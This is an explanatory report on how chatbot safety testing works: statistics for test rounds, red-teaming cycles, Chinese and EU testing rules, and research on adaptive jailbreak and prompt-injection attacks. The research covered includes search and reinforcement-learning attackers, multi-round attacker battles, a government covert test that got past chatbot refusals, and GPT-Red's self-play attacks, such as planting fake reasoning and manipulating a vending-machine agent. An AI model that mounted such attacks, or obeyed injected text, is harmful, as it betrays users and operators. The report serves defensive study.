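The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection. p1 and p2 are the two failure rates. The result is about 370 independent prompts. With 12 prompts per term and a correlation of 0.2, the team would need about 1,200 prompts, or 100 terms. A round of 30 terms would have the same chance of detecting a rise only if the failure rate went from 2% to roughly 11%.

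Even a clear rise may mean only that this month's terms were harder, as probably happened in some of NewsGuard's audits. If the operator has kept the previous version of the product, the team can send the same new prompts to both versions. A difference between the two versions' results then can't be due to the choice of terms.

### How often?

A term that appears at a random moment goes untested for half a test cycle on average. If a repair then takes three days, the public waits an average of 3.5 + 3 = 6.5 days for it with a weekly test and 15 + 3 = 18 days with a monthly one.

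These figures assume that the first test after the term appears will expose the fault. But the team may not have noticed the term by then, or its prompts may happen to get good answers. If each test has a probability d of exposing the fault, the team will miss it in (1 - d)/d tests on average before catching it. When d is one half, that adds an average of one cycle to the delay.

| Time between tests | Average delay if the first test catches the fault | Average delay if each test has an even chance |
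|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3.5 days | 4.5 days |
| 7 days | 6.5 days | 13.5 days |
| 30 days | 18 days | 48 days |
| 90 days | 48 days | 138 days |

If the first test catches the fault, moving from monthly to weekly tests shortens the delay by 11.5 days, while moving from weekly to daily shortens it by only three more. With weekly tests, most of the remaining delay is the repair, so the team would do better to shorten that. Daily rounds must also be smaller if the staff stays the same. Spread over a week, 360 prompts come to about 51 a day, and 51 clean answers give an upper bound of nearly 6% on the failure rate, even if the prompts are independent.

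A weekly round therefore seems a reasonable default for most products, with two exceptions. The operator should test every update before release, since Grok's bad update of July 2025 did its damage within 16 hours. A major event, such as a terrorist attack or a disputed election, also justifies a special round the same day, because people will ask about it that evening.

How fast a team can repair a fault depends partly on how many examples it needs. In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng and colleagues used a language model to write many variations on each jailbreak they had observed, then trained an input filter on the results. With one example of each strategy, the filter reduced the share of attack attempts that succeeded by a factor of more than 240 for attacks similar to those observed and more than 15 for less familiar ones.

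Those results encouraged the idea of responding quickly to new attacks instead of trying to anticipate every one, but they may not carry over to new terms. A filter can learn the structure that variations on a jailbreak share. It could not learn from a single hateful post containing "harbour guest" that hotels use the phrase too.

### HaloGuard's weekly cycle

Astroware AI has designed a seven-day cycle for the HaloGuard filter. For four days, an open pool of red-teamers can attack an assistant that has tools and sits behind the filter. The company then spends three days selecting the successful attacks and retraining the filter on them. If someone invents an attack at a random moment, the next submission deadline is 3.5 days away on average, and retraining takes three more days. The filter can therefore block the attack after an average of 6.5 days, the same as in the weekly example, if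 someone submits it at the first opportunity and the retraining works.

The competition's rules are meant to keep the attacks new. Contributors earn more for better and more original attacks, and a program removes submissions that closely resemble others. Without these rules, contributors could most easily earn a reward by resubmitting a recent winning attack with a few words changed. The organisers also ban attacks on the judge model, because these could win points without exposing any fault in the filter. Submissions must be in English, but contributors may disguise the text, for instance by reversing it.

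Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, extend the cycle to a second filter, which reads the model's reply as the model writes it. They assign each successful attack to the filter that should have stopped it. If that was the reply filter, they add the harmful reply to that filter's training data, along with a safe reply to the same prompt.

They include the safe reply because an early version of the filter mostly judged the question rather than the reply. The developers tested it on 332 prompts, each with one harmful and one safe reply. It flagged only the harmful reply in 13.9% of the pairs, both replies in 45.8% and neither in the rest. They then trained it further on 106,043 replies based on its errors and averaged the new version with the old one. Its mean F1 score on six established tests rose from 72.8 to 83.6, and its false alarms fell by 38%.

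This is good evidence for repairing a filter with matched pairs, at least on static tests. It isn't evidence for the weekly cycle, because the developers credit the improvement to that one large round of extra training. *HaloGuard 1.0* leaves measuring the cycle's effect to future work, which includes running the competition long enough to publish a "hardening curve" of how the filter's resistance changes from one version to the next.

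If fewer attacks succeeded each week, the filter might have improved, or the best attackers might have lost interest. The company could tell these explanations apart by randomly assigning new attackers to the old filter or the new one during the same week.

The cycle is also designed to renew attacks much more than vocabulary. Contributors bring new methods, but the policies that define harm stay the same unless the developers rewrite them. Lenin and colleagues say their policies do not treat an insult or slur on its own as harmful content in a reply. The filter could therefore let through a reply that insulted "harbour guests" and still be working as intended. An operator who cares about new slurs would have to change the policy before a weekly cycle could help.

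### What China and the EU require

Two Chinese documents set the same minimum sizes and pass marks for this kind of testing. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, covers companies that offer generative AI to the public. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a later national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, took effect on 1 November 2025. The table follows the 2025 standard.

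| Material | Minimum size | Update at least | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 10,000 keywords | Weekly | None |
| Questions that test for unsafe content | 2,000 | Monthly | At least 90% acceptable answers to 1,000 or more questions |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | Monthly | At least 95% refused out of 300 or more |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 500 | Monthly | At most 5% refused out of 300 or more |

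The May 2024 draft of *Cybersecurity Technology* and the final 2025 standard kept the weekly and monthly intervals from TC260's 2024 document. The 2024 document only recommends these intervals, and a company that ignored a recommendation could still get a full pass. The 2025 standard puts them in an appendix marked "for reference". Its main text does require 90% acceptable answers and a new assessment after each important update. CSET writes in the introduction to its translation that fierce competition and rapid releases make it unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts.

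A company could meet every numerical requirement and still miss a new slur for months. The intervals apply to updating the lists and questions, and neither document sets an interval for running the tests. They also set no minimum share of new questions, so replacing a single question each month might count as an update. The 90% pass mark is also generous. Under the minimum sizes, a bank of 2,000 questions might contain only 50 about ethnic discrimination. A sample of 1,000 would include about 25 of them, and a chatbot could give unacceptable answers to all 25 and still pass, since it is allowed up to 100 unacceptable answers.

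The requirement to test for needless refusals is more unusual and would be worth copying elsewhere. A chatbot can't pass by refusing everything difficult, because it must answer at least 95% of the sampled questions it shouldn't refuse. Those questions must cover subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and beliefs, along with gender and health.

The same rules also serve political censorship. The risks that the keyword list must cover include terrorism and ethnic hatred, but also subversion of state power and harm to the national image. Companies need at least 200 keywords for each of the eight risks in that group and at least 100 for each of nine kinds of discrimination. CSET's introduction to the draft describes the main aim as stopping AI systems from producing what the Communist Party finds objectionable, including both hate speech and criticism of the Party's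 monopoly on power.

A weekly update can add the name of a protest to the keyword list as easily as a new slur, and the software handles both the same way. The limit on refusals doesn't prevent this kind of censorship, because a chatbot can answer a question about the protest with the government's version of events. Outsiders can tell whether a keyword list is used to protect people or censor them only if they can see its words and the answers the company accepts.

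Outsiders may also find it hard to test a Chinese chatbot. Under the 2024 document, a company had to act against a user who entered illegal or "unhealthy" content three times in a row or five times in a day, for example by suspending the service. The 2025 standard lets each company set its own limit. An independent tester with 90 hostile prompts would soon reach a limit like the 2024 one.

The European Union's AI Act sets no comparable testing interval, minimum number of prompts or limit on refusals. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", to evaluate them with up-to-date methods, carry out and document adversarial testing, and report serious incidents. The article covers the model itself and large-scale harm, so a company that only builds a chatbot on somebody else's model has no duty under Article 55 to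 test it on new slurs.

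## Why do defences that pass fixed tests fail against attackers who adapt?

A chatbot can pass the Chinese standard while giving unacceptable answers to 100 of 1,000 questions. Someone who wants a forbidden answer needs to find only one such question, and can then share it. For the same reason, defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection often fail after doing well in static tests.

### An average and a maximum

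Suppose a static test contains n attacks, a1 to an, which somebody collected before the defence existed. Call the defence D, and let s(a, D) be the probability that attack a succeeds against it. The test measures the mean:

static score = [s(a1, D) + s(a2, D) + ... + s(an, D)] / n

An adaptive attacker chooses only after seeing how the defence responds, so the danger depends on the best attack they can find with the time, money and knowledge they have:

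adaptive score = the largest s(a, D) among all the attacks the attacker can afford to find

An attacker who can try every attack in the test will succeed at least as often as the average attack does, and may succeed far more often. A developer can lower the average success rate by adding old attacks that the defence already blocks, but this doesn't reduce the attacker's chance of success.

For example, a filter might stop 98 of the 100 known attacks in a test, a 2% attack success rate. If 1,000 people a day each pick one of those attacks at random, about 20 succeed. One of them posts the attack that worked on a forum. The next day, 900 people copy it and 100 still pick at random, so about 902 succeed if the copied attack always works. The success rate on the test would still be 2%, but about 90% of actual attempts would get past the filter until somebody repaired it.

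Finding a working attack needn't take long either. An attacker who tries the 100 attacks in random order will reach one of the two that work after about 34 tries on average. An attacker who can write new attacks isn't limited to the list.

### Twelve defences with good scores

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The 14 researchers included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and they presented the paper at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

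All their attacks repeatedly proposed some text, tested how well it worked, and changed the most promising versions. The search attack used one language model to write the changes and another to score the results. The reinforcement learning attack trained the attacking model to produce more of what had worked. The gradient attack, which the researchers used on only one defence, calculated from the target model's internals which small changes to the text would help most. More than 500 people also did this work by hand in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

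The researchers chose the attacks they thought most likely to beat each defence. The table gives the best result from their automated attacks.

| Kind of defence | How it works | Test cases in which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds instructions meant to keep the model on the user's task or make it refuse harmful requests | Spotlighting 99%, RPO 98%, Prompt Sandwiching 95% |
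| Training | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers 100%, StruQ 100%, MetaSecAlign 96% |
| Filtering | Uses a separate program to detect attacks | PromptGuard 94%, Protect AI 90%, Model Armor 90%, PIGuard 71% |
| Secret checks | Runs a hidden check that an injection should disturb | Data Sentinel 100%, MELON 95% |

The defences faced different test cases, so the table can't rank them. The figures for Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and the four filters are for products built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the choice of model makes a big difference to the results. Nasr and colleagues ran the search attack on seven add-on defences, each combined with four models, on 80 simulated office and travel tasks in which an agent reads text from outsiders. The attack succeeded on a task if it found a working injection within 800 tries. It succeeded on at least 90% of tasks in half of the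 28 combinations, but on 47% to 81% in those with GPT-5 Mini. The paper's headline figure of more than 90% for most defences is therefore too high for some products, though the success rate was well above zero even against the best combination.

GPT-5 Mini's results also show how a static test can make a defence look more effective than it is. The standard injection never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with any of the seven defences or with none, but the search attack succeeded against the undefended model on 75% of tasks. A developer who added a useless filter and ran only the static test would have seen a perfect score.

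Filters had particular trouble with injections that resembled ordinary business messages. To catch them, a filter would have to block many real messages too. Some filters already did this. Adding PIGuard reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%.

The researchers compared people with the search attack on 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours people, because hundreds of them could attempt each scenario and the search had a single run. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75% and the search did better than the other two, so one run of the search was roughly as good as a strong competitor.

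Most of the crowd's attempts failed. When GPT-5 Mini had Prompt Sandwiching as its defence, only 0.2% to 0.3% of the submitted injections worked, or about one in 400. The defence still failed when judged by scenario rather than by attempt, because a real attacker could keep the one injection that worked and discard the rest.

Nasr and colleagues left out one kind of defence, in which an agent plans all its actions before reading any outside text. An injection can't add an action to a finished plan, so most of the attacks they were testing would have been bound to fail. This approach limits what any injection can do, including one that nobody has thought of yet, but it doesn't suit tasks in which the agent has to read something, such as an email, to find out what to do next.

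### After the first round

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) measured how much an attacker gains from further tries. They wrote 21 scenarios in which a language model does a job, such as reviewing code or drafting replies to customers, while another model tries to make it break a rule. The attacker gets up to 15 rounds and sees every earlier response. The defender starts each round afresh, as if in a new chat.

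Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender. Each pairing played every scenario five times, for a total of 945 battles. In the first round, attackers never beat Opus or GPT-5.4 and beat Gemini in 1.0% of battles. By round 15, they had beaten Opus in 7.9% of battles, GPT-5.4 in 9.5% and Gemini in 16.8%. The rates were still rising when the battles stopped.

The rates depend on the scoring and on the attacker. Jain and colleagues gave a range of 8.3% to 19.0% in their ICML abstract. The full paper also uses a broader scoring rule that counts forbidden details repeated inside a refusal, which raises the total from 108 successful battles to 152. Opus won 17% of its battles as the attacker and GPT-5.4 won 5%, so a low rate may just mean that the attacker was weak. A model trained to attack, such as OpenAI's GPT‑Red, might have won more battles.

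The large difference between the first round and the fifteenth is also partly due to the experiment's design, because Jain and colleagues revised their scenarios to favour ones where attacks could succeed over several rounds. The experiment shows that a one-round test can miss serious weaknesses, but the size of the difference may not be the same for other tasks.

More rounds also give an attacker more chances to succeed by luck. An attacker that succeeds on 1% of tries and learns nothing would have about a 14% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 tries, which is close to Gemini's 16.8%. To separate learning from luck, Jain and colleagues ran 72 battles, allowing the attacker 15 tries in each. The attacker won 13 of the 36 battles in which it could see its earlier attempts and the replies, and none of the 36 in which it couldn't.

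A result from Google's Gemini suggests that adapting does not always help an attacker. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes an early experiment in which an attacking model had ten turns to jailbreak a target and could see its own history. Repeating the first turn ten times worked better, probably because first tries were already fairly successful. The paper gives a success rate of 20% for single-turn attacks before further tuning, and ten independent tries at that rate would succeed at least once 89% of the time. Adaptation probably matters most when a first try almost never works, which is also when a defence looks safest on a static test.

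Persistence may also make failures worse. *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026) reports tests of up to five rounds in which later answers tended to contain more usable detail and could do more financial damage. Some models that resisted the attacks in early rounds failed in later ones.

An average across scenarios can also hide the weakness that an attacker would exploit. In a larger repeat of two scenarios, Opus revealed a previous user's password in 30 of 60 battles, while Gemini did so in 3. Gemini accepted a forged instruction to approve a scientific paper in 26 of 60, and Opus never did. A company that chose a model by its overall score would pick Opus, even though it revealed the password far more often.

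Jain and colleagues also sent the messages from 62 successful battles again, three times to each of the three models. The messages worked in 67% of trials on the model they had originally beaten and in 12% of trials on the others. This supports the forum example, though a copied attack doesn't always work and often fails on a different model.

A third of those replays failed on the original model even though nobody had repaired it, so a regression test that reruns an old attack only once after a repair may get a safe answer by luck. Teams should run each saved attack several times before and after the repair, then let an adaptive attacker try to get around the change. NIST recommends competitions between human red-teamers as one way to keep security tests up to date with attackers.

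### Four public chatbots in 2026

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested the public chatbots ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling their makers. GAO described the tests in *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), released on 18 November. Investigators randomly assigned two of the chatbots to a scenario about a mass-casualty bombing and two to one about damage to the electrical grid, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*.

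All four platforms responded to the requests with safeguards such as refusals, deleted information or a suspended account. The investigators got around these safeguards with common techniques. Within 12 hours on each platform, they had information that GAO judged sufficient to plan and carry out an attack. The report withholds the prompts and doesn't identify which chatbot gave which answers.

One company discussed more than 300 of the prompts with GAO. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that a third of the replies were harmless answers, a third were refusals and a third steered the conversation towards something safer. Those proportions would look excellent in a static test, but the investigators still got what they wanted.

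OpenAI told GAO that three ChatGPT responses fell short of its policies and that its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, refused the prompts behind them. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* adds that OpenAI reviewed 325 responses and replayed the requests on Astra, which generally refused more often or gave safer alternatives. If the three were among those 325, under 1% of the responses fell short.

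OpenAI's replay is a reasonable regression test, but it is weak evidence that the same investigators would fail today. A person who got a refusal from Astra would try something else, and nobody outside the company has checked the replay.

GAO agreed with Anthropic that the tests included too few trials for statistical significance and that the results can't support comparisons between chatbots. The investigators also drew on outside sources and their experience when they put the plans together, and some of the chatbots' information was wrong, including maps and the date of an event. GAO didn't compare the chatbots with an ordinary web search, so the tests don't measure how much more dangerous the chatbots make an attacker. The tests do show that determined people could get past the safeguards of all four products in less than a day each.

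### Do real attackers have a harder time?

Researchers often give their attackers advantages that a member of the public wouldn't have. Nasr and colleagues assumed plenty of computing power, told some attackers how the defence worked and gave the search attack access to the filters' confidence scores. Against MELON with the model Llama 3.3, the search succeeded in 95% of cases with full information about the defence and in 76% with none, but even 76% is a failure for a security product. The people in the competition didn't know which defences they were facing and still beat every challenge, although they could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, which a real attacker usually can't.

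An attacker can succeed with relatively few tries. When the search attack succeeded, it typically needed between 13 and 110 tries, depending on the model and defence. A person could type 13 messages in less than an hour. GAO's investigators needed no special access and used ordinary paid accounts.

Companies can limit how many requests an account makes, or ban it. OpenAI told reporters that it uses monitoring, human review and enforcement as well as safeguards in the model, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings*. Attacks in *Adaptive Adversaries* hardly ever succeeded in the first round, so banning an account after one hostile message would, in theory, have stopped nearly all of them. But a company would have to recognise that message, and a rule that strict would also ban novelists and security researchers.

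In GAO's tests, enforcement came too late. One company suspended an investigator's account after the testing had finished. Two others removed parts of the chat history, but IBTimes UK reports that the auditors couldn't tell whether this was a safety measure or an error. The sample is small, and firms may act faster against other users. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, said the paid US accounts in the test had a lower risk profile than free or foreign ones. If it watches such accounts less closely, an attacker can avoid some scrutiny by buying a subscription.

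The evidence is better for tracking what a user has already tried. Jain and colleagues found that an attacker won 57% of 54 battles against a defender that forgot everything between rounds. The same attacker won 31% against a defender that remembered the conversation. An attacker can escape that memory by opening a new chat, so a company would need to link the chats on an account. Neither linking chats nor banning an account does much about prompt injection, because the account that receives the hostile email belongs to the victim.

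### What a more expensive attack is worth

A defence that a determined attacker can beat may still stop everyone else. Anthropic told GAO that it assumes any single protection can fail and therefore uses several layers. Suppose each try costs an attacker c, in time or money, and succeeds with probability p. If the tries are independent, the average cost of a success is:

cost of finding an attack = c / p

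At one minute per attempt, a filter that lowers p from 50% to 2% raises the average time to succeed from two minutes to 50. That will put off somebody who is bored or curious, but it won't stop somebody who badly wants the answer or can automate the attempts.

The defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* made attacks harder, though not by much. Without a defence, the search typically needed 13 tries to beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, and PIGuard raised that to 46. With GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded on 75% of tasks without a defence and 47% with Spotlighting. These figures support the claim that an imperfect defence has value, but a defence can also make the model less useful. PIGuard nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed, whereas Spotlighting left GPT-5 Mini about as useful as before.

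A simple defence can work well against an attacker with few tries. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph instructing the defender to distrust later text that contradicted the main task. The attacker's success rate fell from 41% of battles to 26%, even though the attacker could adapt to the new instructions. In the forged-approval scenario, the attacker's wins fell from 13 in 45 battles to none. The paragraph made no difference in the leaked-password scenario, where the attacker still got the password in 18 of 45 battles. With 800 tries instead of 15, Nasr and colleagues' attackers beat similar instructions on most models, so a defence that works well enough against a few tries may be useless against many more.

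Sharing undermines the argument from cost, because only one person has to find the attack. If N people use it and each copy works with probability r, the average cost of a success for each of them is:

cost with sharing = c / (p × N) + c / r

If an attacker spends 50 minutes getting past the filter and then shares the attack, and two copies in three work, each user spends an average of 1.5 minutes trying copies until one succeeds. Divided among 1,000 users, the original 50 minutes adds only 0.05 minutes each, so the average time is about a minute and a half. If the operator finds and blocks the attack after ten people have used it, the original work adds 5 minutes each, and the average is six and a half minutes. The operator can raise the average back towards 50 minutes only by repairing the filter before the attack spreads, or by varying its defences so that an attack on one product fails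 on the next.

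## How much of the attacker's work can be automated?

Operators want to find and repair weaknesses before an attack spreads. Programs are well suited to the search because they can run all night, try thousands of variations and start again after every update. But they need some signal of which attempts worked in order to improve, and they can test only the ideas they generate or receive. Automated attackers are now very good at tasks whose results software can check. There is much less evidence that they can pick up a new slur and get a chatbot to use it.

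### One model attacks another

According to *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026), Perez and colleagues introduced the basic method in 2022 by training one language model to red-team another. The attacker writes a prompt, the target answers it, and a classifier estimates the probability that the answer is toxic. That probability is the attacker's reward, and reinforcement learning makes the attacker more likely to write prompts like those that earned high rewards. Nobody has to write the prompts or grade the answers by hand, so training can continue for as long as the developer pays for the computers.

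Rewards alone can push an attacker towards strings of nonsense that happen to set off the classifier. Developers therefore often add a penalty for moving too far from ordinary language. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, give the ideal outcome of training with both the reward and the penalty:

new probability of a prompt = old probability × e^(R/β) / Z

R is the prompt's average reward, between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Z scales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. When β is small, the penalty is weak, so training favours high rewards more strongly.

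### Why trained attackers repeat themselves

The formula explains much of the problem. Suppose two kinds of prompt are equally common before training and earn average rewards of 0.9 and 0.6. If β is 0.1, the trained attacker will write the more successful kind about 20 times (e^3) as often as the other. Attacks with a reward of 0.6 still expose serious faults in a product, but they would make up less than 5% of the attacker's output.

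Real training can be even more lopsided, because an attacker learns only from prompts it has tried. Once it finds an easy prompt that works, most of its next prompts are similar, and it rarely tries weaknesses that are harder to reach. Yun and colleagues print three sample prompts from an earlier attacker whose training was meant to encourage variety, and all three ask how to find out where somebody is or lives.

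An attacker can have a high success rate while relying mostly on one trick. One way to count its tricks is to square each trick's share of the successes, add the squares and divide 1 by the total. Ten tricks with equal shares count as ten. If one trick accounts for 91% of the successes and nine others for 1% each, the total is 0.829, and the ten count as only about 1.2. A developer who used those successes to repair the product would mostly be repairing one fault.

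In 2024, Beutel and colleagues gave the attacker specific goals and rewarded it for attacks that differed from one another. That helped, but repetitive attacks remain a problem. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft trained attackers with a newer form of reinforcement learning, using GPT-4.1 as the judge. With up to five turns per request, the best attacker got harmful answers from GPT-4.1 on 91% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard set. Models that had only had their safety training removed succeeded on between 11% and 55%, so removing a model's refusals isn't enough to make it a skilled attacker.

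As training went on, though, the attacks settled into a few ways of framing the request. The researchers tried two published remedies. One gave the attacker a bonus for less predictable wording, which helped slightly but was hard to tune. The other kept the wording unpredictable but left the main strategy unchanged. Both remedies work on individual pieces of text, so an attacker can keep the same cover story and reword it.

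The narrowness may also have weakened the defender, which the researchers trained in alternation with the attacker. Training cut the success rate of HarmBench requests against the defender from 18.8% to 4.7%. On a collection of jailbreaks that people had used in the wild, the rate fell only from 39.3% to 24.0%. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues suggest that the defender did worse on these because the attacker had never generated anything like them during training.

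Yun and colleagues' remedy is to train the target at regular intervals to refuse the prompts found so far, so those prompts stop earning rewards. Their program then resets the attacker to its original state and lets it search again. The new attacker succeeded 31% of the time against a target trained on the earlier method's prompts, while the earlier method's attacker succeeded 0.07% of the time against a target trained on the new attacker's prompts. Repeatedly retraining the target added only 6% to the training time.

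This is encouraging for continuous red-teaming, which also alternates between attacks and repairs. But the targets had at most 7 billion parameters, and the same classifier supplied the rewards and scored the results. An attack that the classifier didn't flag as harmful would have counted as a failure in both steps.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

GPT-Red, which OpenAI described in July 2026, is the largest published attempt to train an attacker. It mainly searches for prompt injections. OpenAI used self-play, which means training an attacking model and a defending model against each other. The attacker began as a copy of GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model, and it faced a whole group of defenders. Each round of training goes as follows:

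1. The software picks a defender and gives it an ordinary job, such as researching a question on the web or dealing with email. It also picks a place where an outsider could plausibly have planted text, and a goal for the attacker, such as getting the defender to leak invented private data.
2. GPT-Red receives limited information, typically the user's latest message and the original email, page or file. It drafts an attack, tries it on the defender and revises it. The number of tries is limited, but GPT-Red can sometimes read the full record of what the defender did.
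3. GPT-Red submits a final version. Programs and judge models check that it follows the rules. For example, it may alter one search result but not the search tool itself. An attack that breaks the rules earns nothing.
4. The software inserts the attack, and the defender carries on with its job.
5. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's job.
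6. Training adjusts both models, and the next round begins.

The validity check in step 3 matters because reinforcement learning reinforces any shortcut that increases the reward. Without the check, GPT-Red might learn to win by changing things that no real attacker could reach. The defender's reward depends on finishing its task as well as resisting injection, because otherwise it could succeed by refusing to read any email.

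OpenAI tested whether repeated access to the defender helps an attacker. It gave an untrained attacker either a number of independent tries or the same number in sequence, where the attacker saw each result before trying again. The sequential tries worked better, and their advantage tended to grow with the number of tries. In Google's early experiment with Gemini, by contrast, repeating the first turn worked better than adapting. OpenAI's targets were harder to beat on a first try, which may explain the difference, though the attackers and tasks also differed.

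### Many defenders instead of one

When OpenAI first tried self-play with a single defender, the attacker often ended up using only a narrow class of attacks, much as Microsoft's did. Adding defenders helped, especially when their strengths differed. No single attack beat all of them, so the attacker had to probe each defender for its own weaknesses.

To check this, OpenAI trained an early version of the attacker against nine fixed defenders, then tried the attacks it found against each one on the other eight. The attacks didn't always work on the other defenders, which suggests the attacker had learned to adapt to its opponent. OpenAI also reports that attackers trained without a defender that was also learning did well mainly against the model they were trained against, and were more likely to repeat themselves.

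GPT-Red came up with new methods. One was to plant text that imitates the defender's private reasoning, so that the defender treats the attacker's instruction as its own earlier conclusion. Other researchers independently discovered the same attack at about the same time. In OpenAI's chat tests, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of such attacks, while GPT-5.6, which OpenAI trained on GPT-Red's attacks, resisted 95.9%.

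### How well GPT-Red did

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human competitors on scenarios from a public prompt-injection competition held in late 2025, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red found substantially more successful attacks. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the humans when it had to write a single attack without testing it, and did much better when it could practise on the target.

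Much of the advantage over people may therefore come from practice on the target, and a company can let its own attacker practice without limit. Training also helped, since GPT-Red beat GPT-5.5 when both had the same number of tries. On ten separate data-theft tasks, the two did about equally well on the easy ones, but only GPT-Red kept making progress on the hard ones.

GPT-Red also attacked a real product, a vending machine business in OpenAI's office that an AI agent ran through the messaging service Slack. The agent set prices and ordered stock. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, got the agent to order something worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents too, and cancelled another customer's order. Although this is a single case, it is a more convincing test than the others in one respect, because GPT-Red had only a description of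 the system and a simulated copy to work with.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6 and tested the result. In the competition scenarios, GPT-Red's attack success rate against GPT-5.6 was below 4%, averaged over attempts. On attacks and settings that OpenAI kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between 50% and 89% of attacks. The results differ so much partly because OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's weaker attacks and saved the strongest for the held-out tests.

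Even an average success rate of 4% per attempt isn't necessarily low. If every attempt had a 4% chance and the attempts were independent, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 17 attempts. But OpenAI tested the model without the product's safeguards, so it expects real attackers to succeed less often.

These figures come from OpenAI itself, and GPT-Red is the attacker that GPT-5.6 was best prepared for. An attacker that OpenAI had no part in building would test the training better. OpenAI did rerun the human attacks from the 2025 competition and found that none worked on GPT-5.6, after correcting one grading error. But people wrote those attacks for older models, and nobody in that test revised them after seeing GPT-5.6's replies. Revising attacks in this way defeated most of the defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*.

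OpenAI warns that the comparison with people is incomplete, because humans may find new scenarios or whole classes of attack that GPT-Red missed. GPT-Red has also had less training on multi-turn attacks, image-based attacks and content-policy jailbreaks, the last of which are a large part of any test of contentious terms.

### When software can't tell whether an attack worked

Prompt injection suits this kind of training because software can often check whether an attack worked, such as whether an agent sent a resignation letter, changed a price or revealed a password. Whether an answer is rude or prejudiced is a matter of opinion. For jailbreaks, OpenAI scores each answer on a written scale that measures how close it comes to the most harmful answer possible, so the accuracy of the attacker's reward depends on the scale and the model that applies it.

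OpenAI didn't test how this affects new slurs, so what follows is an inference. Suppose an attacker gets a chatbot to write a post mocking "harbour guests", again using the made-up insult for refugees that is also a hotel term for customers. If the judge model's training data ended before the refugees arrived, the judge may classify the post as a harmless complaint about hotel customers and give it a reward of 0.1, whereas the same post with an old slur would have earned 0.9.

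With β at 0.1, the formula then makes the attack with the old slur about 3,000 (e^8) times as likely as the attack with the new one, if the two started out equally likely. Training would teach the attacker to avoid the new phrase because the judge had missed it. The developer would see almost no failures involving "harbour guest" and might well conclude that the chatbot handled the phrase properly.

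If the judge treated the phrase as abusive in every context, the attacker could earn rewards for harmless requests, such as asking for a hotel's welcome card. A defender trained against that attacker would learn to refuse hotel owners.

Checkable outcomes aren't foolproof either. In one of OpenAI's tests, a model was told never to use certain symbols, and software checked whether it obeyed. The attacker learned to ask for an answer in Chinese, which the software counted as a violation, although few people would call that a successful attack. To prevent a similar trick by defenders, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues give a defender no reward if it answers an English request largely in a non-Latin script, since that could fool the judge. People could see either mistake by reading a few examples, but a mistake about what a new word means is harder to spot because the reader has to know the word.

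### People against programs

Direct comparisons between human and automated attackers have produced opposite results. In 2024, Li, Han and colleagues, in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, had experienced red-teamers from Scale AI attack several defences built on a small open model, using 240 harmful requests from HarmBench. Up to three people tried each request independently, with up to 30 minutes each. The researchers also ran six automated attacks and counted a request as broken if any of them succeeded.

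| Defence | Requests broken by people | Requests broken by at least one automated attack |
|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% |

People won easily, but the test also gave them an advantage by letting them hold a conversation. More than 90% of their successes took more than one turn, while all six automated attacks had to succeed in a single turn. Two of the automated attacks, however, could use the model's internals, which the people couldn't see. Li and colleagues warn against reading the results as a one-to-one comparison or as proof that human red-teaming is superior.

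Automated attackers have since learned to attack over several turns too. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, the strongest attacker succeeded on 79.5% of HarmBench requests against GPT-4.1 in one turn and 91.0% in up to five. These figures aren't directly comparable with those in the table, because GPT-4.1 is a different target and the requests were not all the same, but they show that the large gap in 2024 came partly from comparing single-turn attacks with multi-turn ones.

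In Li and colleagues' results, harassment and bullying requests were harder for the automated attacks than for people, which probably matters more for contentious terms. There were only 21 such requests, so this is a hint at most. A plausible reason is that an insult aimed at a particular person has to suit that person, and people are good at working out what will hurt someone.

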